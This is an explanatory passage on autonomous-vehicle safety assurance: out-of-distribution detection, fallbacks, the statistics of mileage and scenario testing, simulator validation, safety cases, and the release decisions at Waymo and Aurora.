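Other teams have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts and to advice on treating sepsis. This shows that the method is usable, but not that it produces safer components than other methods would. AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, and much less for those that learn by trial and error.

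### ISO/PAS 8800

For the car industry, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI component, by systematic errors or by random hardware faults. It brings together problems that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 handle separately. A vehicle could miss a pedestrian because of a gap in the training data, a programming mistake or a damaged memory chip, and a team that considers only one of these causes has not dealt with the hazard.

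ISO's draft of August 2024 includes clauses on deriving safety requirements, setting metrics and thresholds, choosing AI technologies and system architectures, and managing data. These overlap considerably with AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues say supported the document's development. Even with this guidance, learned components remain harder to assure than conventional ones. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still find gaps to close before AI-based systems reach a comparable level of integrity, and expect a combination of extended methods to close them only partly.

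### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A learned component can give a confident answer about something unlike anything in its training data. Hodge and colleagues describe one common cause, *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change while the correct answers for them stay the same. For example, a network trained on daytime images may not recognise a pedestrian at night. Thick fog or a loose camera mounting that blurs the picture can cause the same problem.

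SMIRK checks for unfamiliar images with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network learns to accurately reconstruct images like those in its training data. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the image as unfamiliar and does not brake. SMIRK needed this check because the pedestrian detector alone gave false detections in 0.21% of images, twice the permitted rate.

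With the check in place, false detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, but missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 92% were images of the only adult man in the test set, a construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers. About half of the original 330 false detections were real children whose position the network had marked too inaccurately, so braking for them would have been right. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it continues to ignore it, which makes a wrong rejection worse.

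This trade-off is easier to defend in SMIRK than in a driverless car. SMIRK assists a human driver, who can brake for a pedestrian it misses but can't prevent a sudden false stop. A driverless car should not treat unfamiliar input as safe to ignore. It could slow down while it gathers more images, which would usually be less dangerous than either braking fully or carrying on.

### Recognising the edge of the domain and handing over

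The car also has to detect when it is leaving its operational design domain, whose boundary may be unclear. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and then encounters sleet, which falls between the two. Sometimes the system must rely on an indirect measurement, as when a car uses its wipers' rain sensor to estimate whether the rain is too heavy. Designers can also build in a margin. A drone that is safe in winds below 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit, because its measurements are imperfect and delayed. If the wind speed fluctuates around the limit, the drone should stay in its cautious mode for a while rather than switch back and forth.

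Handing control to a person takes time. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in that time, so it must detect the limit of its operating conditions at least that far ahead. Handing over unexpectedly can also be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues consider a ship that should return control to its crew when a channel becomes too narrow. It could wait too long, or hand over in a wide channel when the crew isn't ready. Choosing a wider route might avoid the handover.

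The person may not respond, and a driverless taxi has nobody to ask, so the system needs a *fallback*, a safe action it can take by itself. The fallback must not depend on whatever has just failed. For example, a car can't rely on pulling over if it has lost its only view of the hard shoulder.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually the right fallback for a slow robot in an empty corridor, but a car that brakes on a motorway for a sign meant for the exit lane may be hit from behind. Robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco got in the way of emergency crews, and a drone blown out to sea can't safely land where it is.

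Hawkins and colleagues suggest that if an insulin pump loses its connection to a patient's records, it should be prevented from changing the dose until the connection returns or a clinician acts. But an unchanged dose becomes dangerous if blood sugar rises, so the design should include an alarm that brings someone in time.

To choose a fallback, designers have to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car loses its long-range sensor on a motorway. If it stops in its lane and waits 20 minutes for recovery, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being hit each minute, the total risk is about 1 in 100. If it drives slowly for two minutes to the next exit, at a risk of 1 in 5,000 per minute, the total is 1 in 2,500, which is 25 times lower. If the car loses all its forward sensors, however, driving on might carry a risk of 1 in 20 per minute, and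 it should stop at once. The car therefore needs more than one fallback and a reliable way to tell which fault has occurred, and each fallback goes through the design loop as well.

### Removing the hazard while it is still possible

ISO/IEC's order of preference, which puts safer design before protective devices and warnings, applies to the crossing too. The team could choose a route with no pedestrian crossings, which would remove the hazard. It could also limit the car to 30 km/h. With the same delays and brakes as in the first table, the car would stop in about 17 metres instead of 50, and any collision would be less severe. A second sensor is a protective device, so it comes after these design changes, and a sound to warn pedestrians comes last.

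A slow car may provoke dangerous overtaking on a fast road, but at the concept stage the team can choose roads where 30 km/h is normal. Later, the company may have promised passengers a faster journey, bought sensors to suit it and signed contracts for the route. Adding a monitor or a warning then looks much cheaper than changing the service, even if it improves safety less and adds parts that can fail, as the washer pump did.

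The company can still remove the hazard later by withdrawing from the dangerous roads, as California in effect made Waymo do on state freeways, but by then the company has already exposed the public to it.

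## How much can testing show before release?

To avoid exposing the public to a dangerous design, a company has to find the danger in testing. The most direct way to test a self-driving car is to drive it and count what goes wrong. Measuring the death rate this way takes far more driving than any company can do before release, so makers also use other methods, each with its own assumptions.

### The mileage calculation

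Suppose a car causes r deaths per mile on average, where r is very small. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). The test team wants to drive far enough that a car with an unacceptable death rate would probably have killed someone by then. For confidence C, it sets the chance of a clean run to 1 − C and solves for n:

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, did this calculation for US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so

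n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Waymo's 4,000 robotaxis could cover that distance in four months at the same pace, but the company has that many on the road only because it has already released them.

"95% confidence" means that a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of completing the test without a death. It doesn't mean that the car is 95% likely to be safer than a human driver. A team can shorten the test by accepting less confidence. Betschinske and colleagues note that the worked example in ISO 21448 uses 67%, which would reduce the required distance from 275 million miles to about 102 million. But a car exactly as deadly as the average driver would then have a 33% chance of passing.

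### After a crash or an update

The 275-million-mile requirement applies only if nobody dies during the test. If the team decides beforehand to tolerate one death, it needs 435 million miles, and for two deaths 578 million. It can't decide this after a death has occurred. If a team plans a 275-million-mile test but extends it to 435 million after one death, a car exactly at the limit gets a second way to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore treat the original test as failed, and the team has to start again.

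It takes even more driving to measure a death rate precisely, or to show that a car is slightly better than human drivers. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the team has to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock give these distances, all for 95% confidence:

| What the team wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
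| The rate is no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row are long enough to give an 80% chance of proving that a car is better when it really is 20% better. If the car is only 5% better, the distance needed to prove a lower death rate rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

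The calculation also requires the car and its surroundings to stay the same throughout. If a company updates its software every month, those hundred cars drive about 1.8 million miles between updates, less than 1% of the 275 million. Strictly, the count starts again after each update. Most updates change little, so discarding all the earlier miles wastes useful evidence, but a company that counts them all is assuming that the update did no harm.

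### Ways to need fewer miles

The simplest way to shorten the test is to count milder events. US drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for every death, so a team that counts injuries needs only 3.9 million miles without one. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) suggests using minor outcomes as a guide when serious ones are too rare to measure, because the two tend to rise and fall together. But an automated car may not have the same ratio as human drivers. It could avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still, very occasionally, fail to recognise a lorry across the road.

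Teams can also estimate collision rates from near misses. Suppose a car comes within one second of a collision once every 1,000 miles, and within half a second once every 30,000 miles. If the next half-second also makes the event 30 times rarer, the car will collide about once every 900,000 miles, and the team can estimate this from a few hundred thousand miles of driving. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies that used a more rigorous version, *extreme value analysis*. The estimates agreed with traffic statistics and took much less driving, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. The method also assumes that collisions are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. A car that never detects a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, so the team can learn little about the risk of that collision from how often the car brakes late.

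*Disengagements*, the occasions when a test driver takes over or the car hands back control, are a less reliable proxy. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that a nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, while an inattentive one may miss a danger that passes by luck. A falling disengagement rate also doesn't prove that the latest update was an improvement. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over, and its published road data include the contacts that the simulations predict (Waymo, 2020). This is more informative than a count of takeovers if the simulations are accurate.

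**Prior evidence.** Makers know something about a car's safety before they test it on the road. Zhao and colleagues use a *Bayesian* calculation, which starts with the makers' confidence before road testing and updates it with the results. Suppose the makers are 90% sure that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues assume the worst about the other 10%, that the car's death rate is just above that of human drivers. The odds are then 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1. Miles without a death improve the odds because a bad car is less likely to achieve them. After n such miles, the factor is about e^(rn), where r is the human death rate per mile, so 69 million miles are enough. Makers who are only 10% sure need a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

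The shorter distance therefore depends on the 90%, a very strong belief about a car that has driven little on the road. Evidence for it could come from a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but somebody still has to turn that evidence into a number. Betschinske and colleagues recommend starting with no opinion until there is an accepted way to do this. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one of Zhao's co-authors accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the confidence people start with.

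The same approach can carry evidence over to a new software version. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million clean miles. If the makers are certain that the update made nothing worse, the new version needs no further driving. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million, more than the old version needed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. Even with an assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

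**Testing the parts.** A team can split a rare event into steps and test each one. Suppose a car is allowed to brake for no reason at most once in 10 million miles. Showing this directly would take about 30 million miles without such an event. For the car to brake this way, the software has to predict a collision wrongly, and the decision logic then has to act on the prediction. If wrong predictions occur once in 10,000 miles, a million miles are enough to estimate their rate. To stay within the limit, the logic must act on at most one in 1,000 of them, and showing that takes about 3,000 wrong predictions that don't lead to braking. Collecting these on the road would again take 30 million miles. The method therefore saves driving only if the team can reuse recordings from earlier vehicles, and Betschinske and colleagues say the team must then show that the recordings resemble what the new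 car will encounter.

If two sensors fail independently, testing them separately could require far fewer encounters than testing them as a pair. If each misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, both will miss the same one once in 100 million. Supporting that claim would take about 30,000 encounters without a miss for each sensor, instead of 300 million for the pair. This advantage disappears if the sensors share a weakness, such as relying on the same washer pump to keep them clean.

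Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving, including these, and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road testing. Companies already use one of the ten, replaying recorded sensor data through new software, which avoids a new road campaign after every software change. But if engineers move a camera, the old recordings show the road from the wrong position.

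### Scenario-based testing, step by step

A mile on an empty road reveals little about a mature system, so developers concentrate on situations that could go wrong. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) describes this scenario-based approach as the dominant response to the mileage problem. It usually goes as follows:

1. **Collect scenarios** from crash records, recorded driving and the hazard analysis. One might be "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle".
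2. **Set parameter ranges.** The car might travel at 20–50 km/h and the pedestrian at 1–3 m/s, and the pedestrian might come into view 5–40 metres ahead. The team also estimates how often each value occurs in real traffic.
3. **Sample** specific combinations, such as 42 km/h, 1.8 m/s and 17 metres.
4. **Run** each combination, mostly in simulation.
5. **Score** the result. Myers and Saigol propose some absolute rules, such as never causing a collision when everyone else behaves reasonably, and a severity grade for everything else. Breaking an absolute rule once fails the whole system.
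6. **Weight** the results by how often each scenario occurs on the road.

Sampling in proportion to real traffic wastes most of the runs on easy cases. In *importance sampling*, the team runs hard cases more often than they occur in real traffic, then corrects for the difference. Suppose only 1% of real cut-ins leave a gap of less than five metres, but the team gives half of its 1,000 runs such a gap. If 40 of those 500 runs end in a crash and none of the other 500 do, the estimated crash probability for cut-ins is 8% × 1%, or 0.08%. *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) describes an early version of this method, based on 213,309 miles of driving recorded in Michigan.

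The invented results below show how the weighting works.

| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Runs | Crashes | Crash probability | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in sharply | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.4 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle | 50 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| Another vehicle runs a red light | 10 | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 0.2 |
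| Total | | 17,000 | 62 | | 0.8 |

Red-light runners cause most of the simulated crashes but account for only a quarter of the estimated risk. Cut-ins account for half, but that estimate is based on just two crashes, so the true contribution could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.4 per million miles. The team should therefore use its next runs to test cut-ins, even though the car handles them well.

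The total covers only the scenarios on the list. If the car meets something unlisted once in a million miles and always hits it, the true crash rate is 1.8 per million miles instead of 0.8. The scenario frequencies are also uncertain. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that how often an automated car meets a scenario depends partly on the car itself. For example, other drivers cut in front of a cautious car that leaves long gaps more often than they did with the human drivers who supplied the data. Results may also not hold for values between those tested. A car that brakes in time at 30 km/h and at 34 km/h usually does so at 32 km/h, but Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that nearby values don't always give similar results.

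Simulation makes it easier to do many runs, but even millions of runs may not show whether a car is safe enough. Myers and Saigol consider a scenario that occurs on most journeys and is allowed to cause a severe crash at most once in 10 million runs. If the car completes 10 million runs without a severe crash, the team still can't claim to have met the limit, because a car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of doing the same. The team would need about 30 million runs without a severe crash. Three severe crashes in 10 million runs wouldn't prove the car unsafe either, because a car at the limit would have an 8% chance of three or more.

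The method applies its risk limit to each scenario separately, as carmakers' checks do for each hazard, so a developer can double the total permitted risk by splitting one scenario into two.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), who worked at Waymo, describe in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* how the company tested its cars before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In every test scenario, another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve. Waymo compares the result with that of a computer model of an unimpaired human driver who is always watching the danger.

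The model's reaction times come from data on real drivers. It reacts faster in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the model harder for the car to match. Waymo tests three responses for the model (braking alone, swerving left and swerving right) and counts the best outcome. No human is always this attentive or always chooses the best response. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when responding to someone else's mistake.

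Waymo started with the scenarios from its suburban service near Phoenix and looked for differences in the new areas. Its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians there, and in San Francisco they were 50 times as likely to encounter a crowd. The engineers added scenarios such as a pedestrian breaking away from a group or jumping out of the back of a delivery truck. They left out roundabouts because the new service area had none. They also made sure that the set could be used to distinguish good driving from bad, since a crash that nobody could avoid doesn't show how well the car drives.

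The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict. The car had to do at least as well as the model on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. It had to do so in each group, for vehicles overall, and for pedestrians and cyclists overall. It passed, but Kusano and colleagues don't report the number of collisions in each group, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

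Requiring a pass in every group is a strength, because good results with cars can't offset bad ones with cyclists. But the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the results don't give a crash rate. The tests also leave out sensor failures and collisions in which a third vehicle hits the car after it swerves or stops. They would not show whether the car passes a stopped school bus or drives into a closed lane, because they only cover situations where another road user does something surprising.

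Waymo also checked the set against its road tests. It reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted that another road user would have started a collision. The set didn't cover 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways that the engineers hadn't anticipated. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but it found these gaps after more than ten years of road testing, and the next few hundred cases would probably include more scenarios that the set doesn't cover.

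The results still needed interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version. Kusano and colleagues found that the new version braked early and hard, while the old one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour more cautious, and the car still met the criterion, so they made no change. Their explanation is plausible, but a company about to launch will more readily explain away a bad result than a good one. An independent reviewer should examine such cases.

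### Is the simulator credible?

All 13,000 results came from simulation, so their accuracy depends on the simulator. Waymo mostly feeds it sensor data recorded on a test track or on the road, which preserves the noise that real sensors produce. Waymo generates artificial sensor data for scenarios too dangerous or impractical to stage. The simulator also adds realistic delays to each part of the software, because the software would otherwise react faster than it does in the car.

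Before each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software, using soft dummies that the car can hit safely. It applies two criteria:

- The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track.
- In most runs, the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, which means that it doesn't brake too well.

Kusano and colleagues conclude that the simulator gives a conservative estimate of collisions. They also ran the whole set of scenarios about ten times with the same software, and the collision results for a group rarely changed by more than 1.5% of its scenarios.

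The track comparison is useful, but 70 scenarios are only about 0.5% of the set, and none of them tests a conflict with another vehicle, because hitting one would be dangerous. Comparing total collisions can also hide errors. If the car hits the dummy in five track runs and the simulator predicts collisions in six other runs, the simulator passes this criterion despite being wrong about eleven runs. A better comparison would report how often the simulator and the track agree on each scenario, and how much the impact speeds differ.

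Teams need to check the rest of the method as well as the simulator. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* asks for evidence that the scenario database, the sampling method and the track equipment are also valid. An accurate simulator will still give the wrong crash rate if the team has underestimated how often pedestrians step into the road.

### Track tests and the risk of testing on the road

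On a test track, a team can run the real car with its real sensors and create a rare event on demand. But each event takes time to set up, and a track is much simpler than a street. The tests can also endanger the staff. Waymo planned its track sessions using STPA, the method applied to the depot van. The staff first rehearse with only one vehicle or person moving at a time, and they mark a line that the others must not cross.

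Testing on public roads is the most likely way to find situations that nobody thought of, but it puts people at risk who haven't agreed to take part. In the 275-million-mile test from the mileage formula, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would kill three people on average. The 11-billion-mile test for a car that is 20% safer would involve about 99 deaths, compared with 124 if human drivers covered the same distance. The test would save lives if those miles replaced ordinary journeys, but it would add about 99 deaths if they were extra journeys.

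Companies reduce the risk by introducing the cars in stages. Waymo (2020) describes starting in a new place with manual driving, then letting the car drive itself with a trained operator on board, and removing the operator only after a separate decision. By September 2020, its cars had driven themselves for more than 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of those miles were without an operator. Even if the cars had not crashed in those 74,000 miles, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that they crashed less than once in about 25,000 miles.

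An operator makes testing safer, but the results then reflect the car and the operator together. The operator may also become a weaker safeguard as the car improves. Zhao and colleagues expect operators to become less alert and more trusting when they rarely have to step in, so they may be least prepared for the rare failures that remain.

### Refuting a claim and establishing one

A short test can show that a car is dangerous. At human drivers' death rate, 10 million miles of driving would produce 0.11 deaths on average, and the chance of two or more fatal crashes would be about 0.5%. A team whose car had two could be fairly sure that it was worse than the average driver. If nobody died, the team would have learned very little, because a car ten times as deadly as human drivers would cover the same distance without a death about a third of the time. A single failed run in an accurate simulation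 can disprove the claim that a car always stops for a pedestrian in its path, but 13,000 successful runs can't prove it.

Before release, a company can establish fairly well how often its car has minor crashes and how it handles the situations its engineers thought to test. It can't show that the car's death rate is as low as human drivers' without relying on assumptions about proxies, prior confidence or independent parts. It also can't show that its list of scenarios is complete.

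Developers still have to decide when to stop testing. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, found that they combine engineering judgement with preset requirements, coverage measures, mileage targets and comparisons with human drivers. Some also look for saturation, the point at which further driving no longer produces surprises. Saturation is a sensible reason to stop looking for common problems, but a fault that appears once in 10 million miles would probably not have shown up by then. One participant stressed how hard it is to know how much road data is enough to call a system mature.

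## How is the decision to deploy made?

Test results alone can't show whether a system is ready, so the people who approve a release also have to weigh hazard analyses, design reviews and plans for handling accidents. Many developers organise this material into a safety case for a stated use and setting.

### Building a safety case

A safety case starts with the broad claim that the system is safe enough and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. The argument explains why the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one. The context states the conditions in which the claims hold, and the assumptions are statements accepted without evidence.

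The invented case below is for a driverless shuttle that shares a path with pedestrians. It covers operation both inside and outside the planned conditions, as does the model that Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

- Claim 1: The shuttle is safe enough to run between the station and the hospital.
  - *Context:* a 2 km path, daylight, a top speed of 18 km/h and a written acceptance criterion
  - *Argument:* the shuttle is safe in its planned conditions and stays safe if it leaves them
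  - Claim 1.1: It is safe on the path in daylight.
    - *Context:* the list of hazardous scenarios
    - Claim 1.1.1: It stops for anyone about to cross its lane.
      - *Assumption:* nobody on the path moves faster than 2 m/s
      - *Evidence:* brake tests in which it stops within 2.5 seconds, and sensor tests in which it detects everyone within 5 metres of its lane
    - Claim 1.1.2: Its doors do not trap passengers.
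      - *Evidence:* door tests
  - Claim 1.2: It stays safe if darkness or fog arrives.
    - *Evidence:* trials in which it pulls over and stops

The shuttle takes half a second to react and another two seconds to stop. In that time, a person moving at 2 m/s covers 5 metres, so the shuttle only needs to watch 5 metres on each side of its lane. Then a hire company puts electric scooters outside the station, and people ride them along the path at 6 m/s. A rider who turns towards the lane crosses the watched strip in 0.8 seconds, and by then the shuttle has slowed only to about 15 km/h.

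Every test result is still correct, but together they no longer support claim 1.1.1. Claims 1.1 and 1 depend on it, so they fail too, while the claims about doors and fog are unaffected. The team could keep scooters off the path or extend the watched strip to 15 metres and test the sensors again. Slowing the shuttle wouldn't be practical, because it would have to travel at 3 km/h to stop in time.

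Engineers often draw such a case as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the reasoning that links them, circles refer to evidence, and ovals marked "A" contain assumptions. Solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context. The arrows must not form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, which helps a reviewer see how much depends on the assumed speed of people on the path. The standard warns that using the notation doesn't make an argument true.

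One of the standard's examples assumes that "all credible hazards have been identified". That is a lot to accept without evidence, since a missing hazard has no branch in the diagram. Hawkins and colleagues instead require a separate argument that the list of hazards is good enough. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *confidence argument* because it gives reasons to trust the main argument about risk.

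UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case based on claims. Its third edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard lists many topics to consider, but UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. Loba and colleagues say that UL 4600 gives no process for constructing the argument. Two developers can therefore follow the standard and write very different cases.

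### Waymo's twelve criteria

In 2020, Waymo required a new readiness decision for any new operating mode (such as driving without a trained operator), software upgrade, major hardware change or significantly wider operational design domain. The company's 2025 summary mentions only "safety-relevant" software updates, so someone must first decide which updates qualify. That decision also needs care, because even a change to how the car cleans its sensors could affect safety.

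*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo sorts hazards into three layers. *Architectural* hazards come from how the vehicle is built, such as a blind spot between sensors. *Behavioural* hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. *In-service operational* hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. The layers overlap, and some methods cover all three.

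Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo uses to review a release.

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazard analyses, the estimated risk from each cause, and the share of the resulting safety requirements that engineers have implemented and verified |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How hard each known weakness would be to exploit, and how much harm an attack could do |
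| 3. Verification and validation | Results of the checks attached to each requirement, and the risk from any requirement that hasn't passed |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and likely injuries in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
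| 6. Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, including delays to other vehicles |
| 7. Rules of the road | Scenario tests of traffic rules, and success rates on the road or in simulation |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | A review of notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, drawn from all the criteria |
| 9. High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, performance in them, and how often new ones turn up |
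| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs from road and virtual tests, each rated by its worst plausible outcome, and whether staff have dealt with them all |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and whether staff resolve the riskier ones on time |
| 12. Field safety | Reports from cars in service, and checks that the monitoring programme works well |

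The list covers much more than crash rates. Criterion 6 covers cars that block the road without hitting anything, and criterion 7 covers cars that pass stopped school buses. But several criteria, including the first and third, partly measure whether staff have completed a process, and a team can finish every planned hazard analysis and still miss a hazard.

Waymo's executives use their judgement to weigh the twelve results rather than combining them into a single score, because nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources. No criterion outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a deployment.

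Giving every criterion an automatic veto could block many sound releases. If each of 12 criteria wrongly failed a sound release one time in twenty, and the errors were independent, 46% of sound releases would fail at least one. But letting executives overrule a failed criterion also lets them explain away a real failure. They should therefore record every missed target and their reason for approving the release anyway, so that a later reviewer can check whether the reason was right.

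### Who decides, and what they approve

Three groups at Waymo take part in the decision. Each evaluation method has an owner, a specialist who recommends targets and reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, approves the targets and then decides on the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation.

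The board also sets conditions for the release. It can exclude dense fog from the ODD, limit the total mileage, release the update to the fleet gradually, or allow fewer miles in a city with less predictable weather. Separate reviews check that staff can run the service and respond to incidents.

Unlike these reviews, Waymo's safety case argues that the company's methods, applied consistently, will produce releases that are safe enough. Waymo has to show that each criterion is reasonable and that the evidence for meeting it is credible. This approach suits a company that updates its software often, because it doesn't have to write a new case each time. But a flaw in the method can affect every release it is used to approve.

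### How Aurora does it

Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in the southern United States, writes separate safety cases for different vehicles and ways of operating them. They all draw on one framework, whose top claim is that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. In the version published by Aurora, five claims support it:

- the vehicle drives safely in normal operation (*proficient*)
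- it stays safe when something fails (*fail-safe*)
- the company evaluates and resolves safety problems (*continuously improving*)
- the vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events (*resilient*)
- the organisation itself is *trustworthy*

Aurora (2022) reported about 200 claims for driving with an operator on board, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless lorries that customers own and run. Removing the operator eliminates some claims, such as those about hiring and training operators, but adds far more. Each claim goes to a team that has to produce the evidence. A board of senior leaders can then approve the operation, restrict it or postpone it.

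Aurora promised not to launch without an operator until it had closed its safety case, and reported that the case was 97% closed at the end of October 2024. The percentage of claims closed is a poor measure of risk, because the remaining claims could concern paperwork or whether the lorry detects a stopped car. Aurora's rule that the whole case must be closed before launch is therefore sensible.

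A change of vehicle requires a new safety case. Aurora closed one for its second-generation lorry and hardware before introducing the lorries in July 2026, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Aurora's approach gives a reviewer a specific list of claims about one lorry, while Waymo's is easier to repeat for frequent updates. At both companies, though, employees decide what evidence is sufficient.

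### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the damage if the decision turns out to be wrong. It also produces evidence that the company can't get from tests. A typical sequence has four stages.

| Stage | What the company must learn before going further | What this stage can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Trained operator on board | What would have happened without each takeover, and whether the car can reach a safe stop by itself | Whether the service works with no one to step in |
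| No operator, employees as passengers | Whether remote staff, recovery crews and police can deal with a stopped car | How children, drunk people or wheelchair users will use it |
| Public service in a small area | Whether crashes, near misses and blocked roads are as rare as predicted | How the car copes with different streets and weather |
| Wider service | Whether each new area brings new hazards, and whether staff can handle many stopped cars at once | Whether the next area or software version will be safe |

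Removing the operator is the biggest step, and Waymo reviews it in the most detail. Limiting rides to employees avoids putting public passengers at risk but does not protect pedestrians, so the company should have good evidence about the car's driving before this stage begins.

An operator is also different from an observer. After Aurora began driverless operations in 2025, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora told Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, that the request wasn't related to safety problems and that observers "could be in any seat" because they didn't interact with the moving truck. An observer like this can help after a breakdown but can't prevent a crash, so the company should count these trips as driverless when it assesses the risk.

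Limiting mileage reduces harm directly. For example, a fleet might drive a million miles a day with an update whose fault seriously injures someone once every million miles. If the company takes five days to find the fault and withdraw the update, a full release would injure five people on average. Releasing the update to only 2% of the cars would reduce that average to 0.1.

But if staff notice the fault only when it injures someone, the small release would run for 50 days on average before they noticed, and the company would probably have expanded it by then. If the fault also causes 100 near misses for every injury, the small release would produce about ten in five days, and staff could find the fault from those. Staged release therefore works best when the company looks for early signs of danger and decides in advance which signs would make it stop or go back a stage.

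### How far can outsiders trust the decision?

A company that has spent years building a product wants to conclude that it is safe. Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Favarò and colleagues concede that this criticism may apply to Waymo's case. They added columns for limitations and counter-arguments. The lead writers are safety experts who didn't develop the methods they describe, and another internal reviewer then checks the case for bias.

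These precautions are useful, but all these people work for Waymo. The counter-argument column also records why the company rejected each alternative, so by design it contains objections the writers believe they have answered.

A better approach is to have people search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. In the shuttle case, a reviewer could attach "scooters travel at 6 m/s" to the assumption about speed, and the claims that depend on it would stay unresolved until the team had dealt with the challenge. SCSC recommends this kind of critical review. A company could also test its reviewers by planting ten errors in a practice case. If they found only four, it would have good reason to doubt their approval of the real one.

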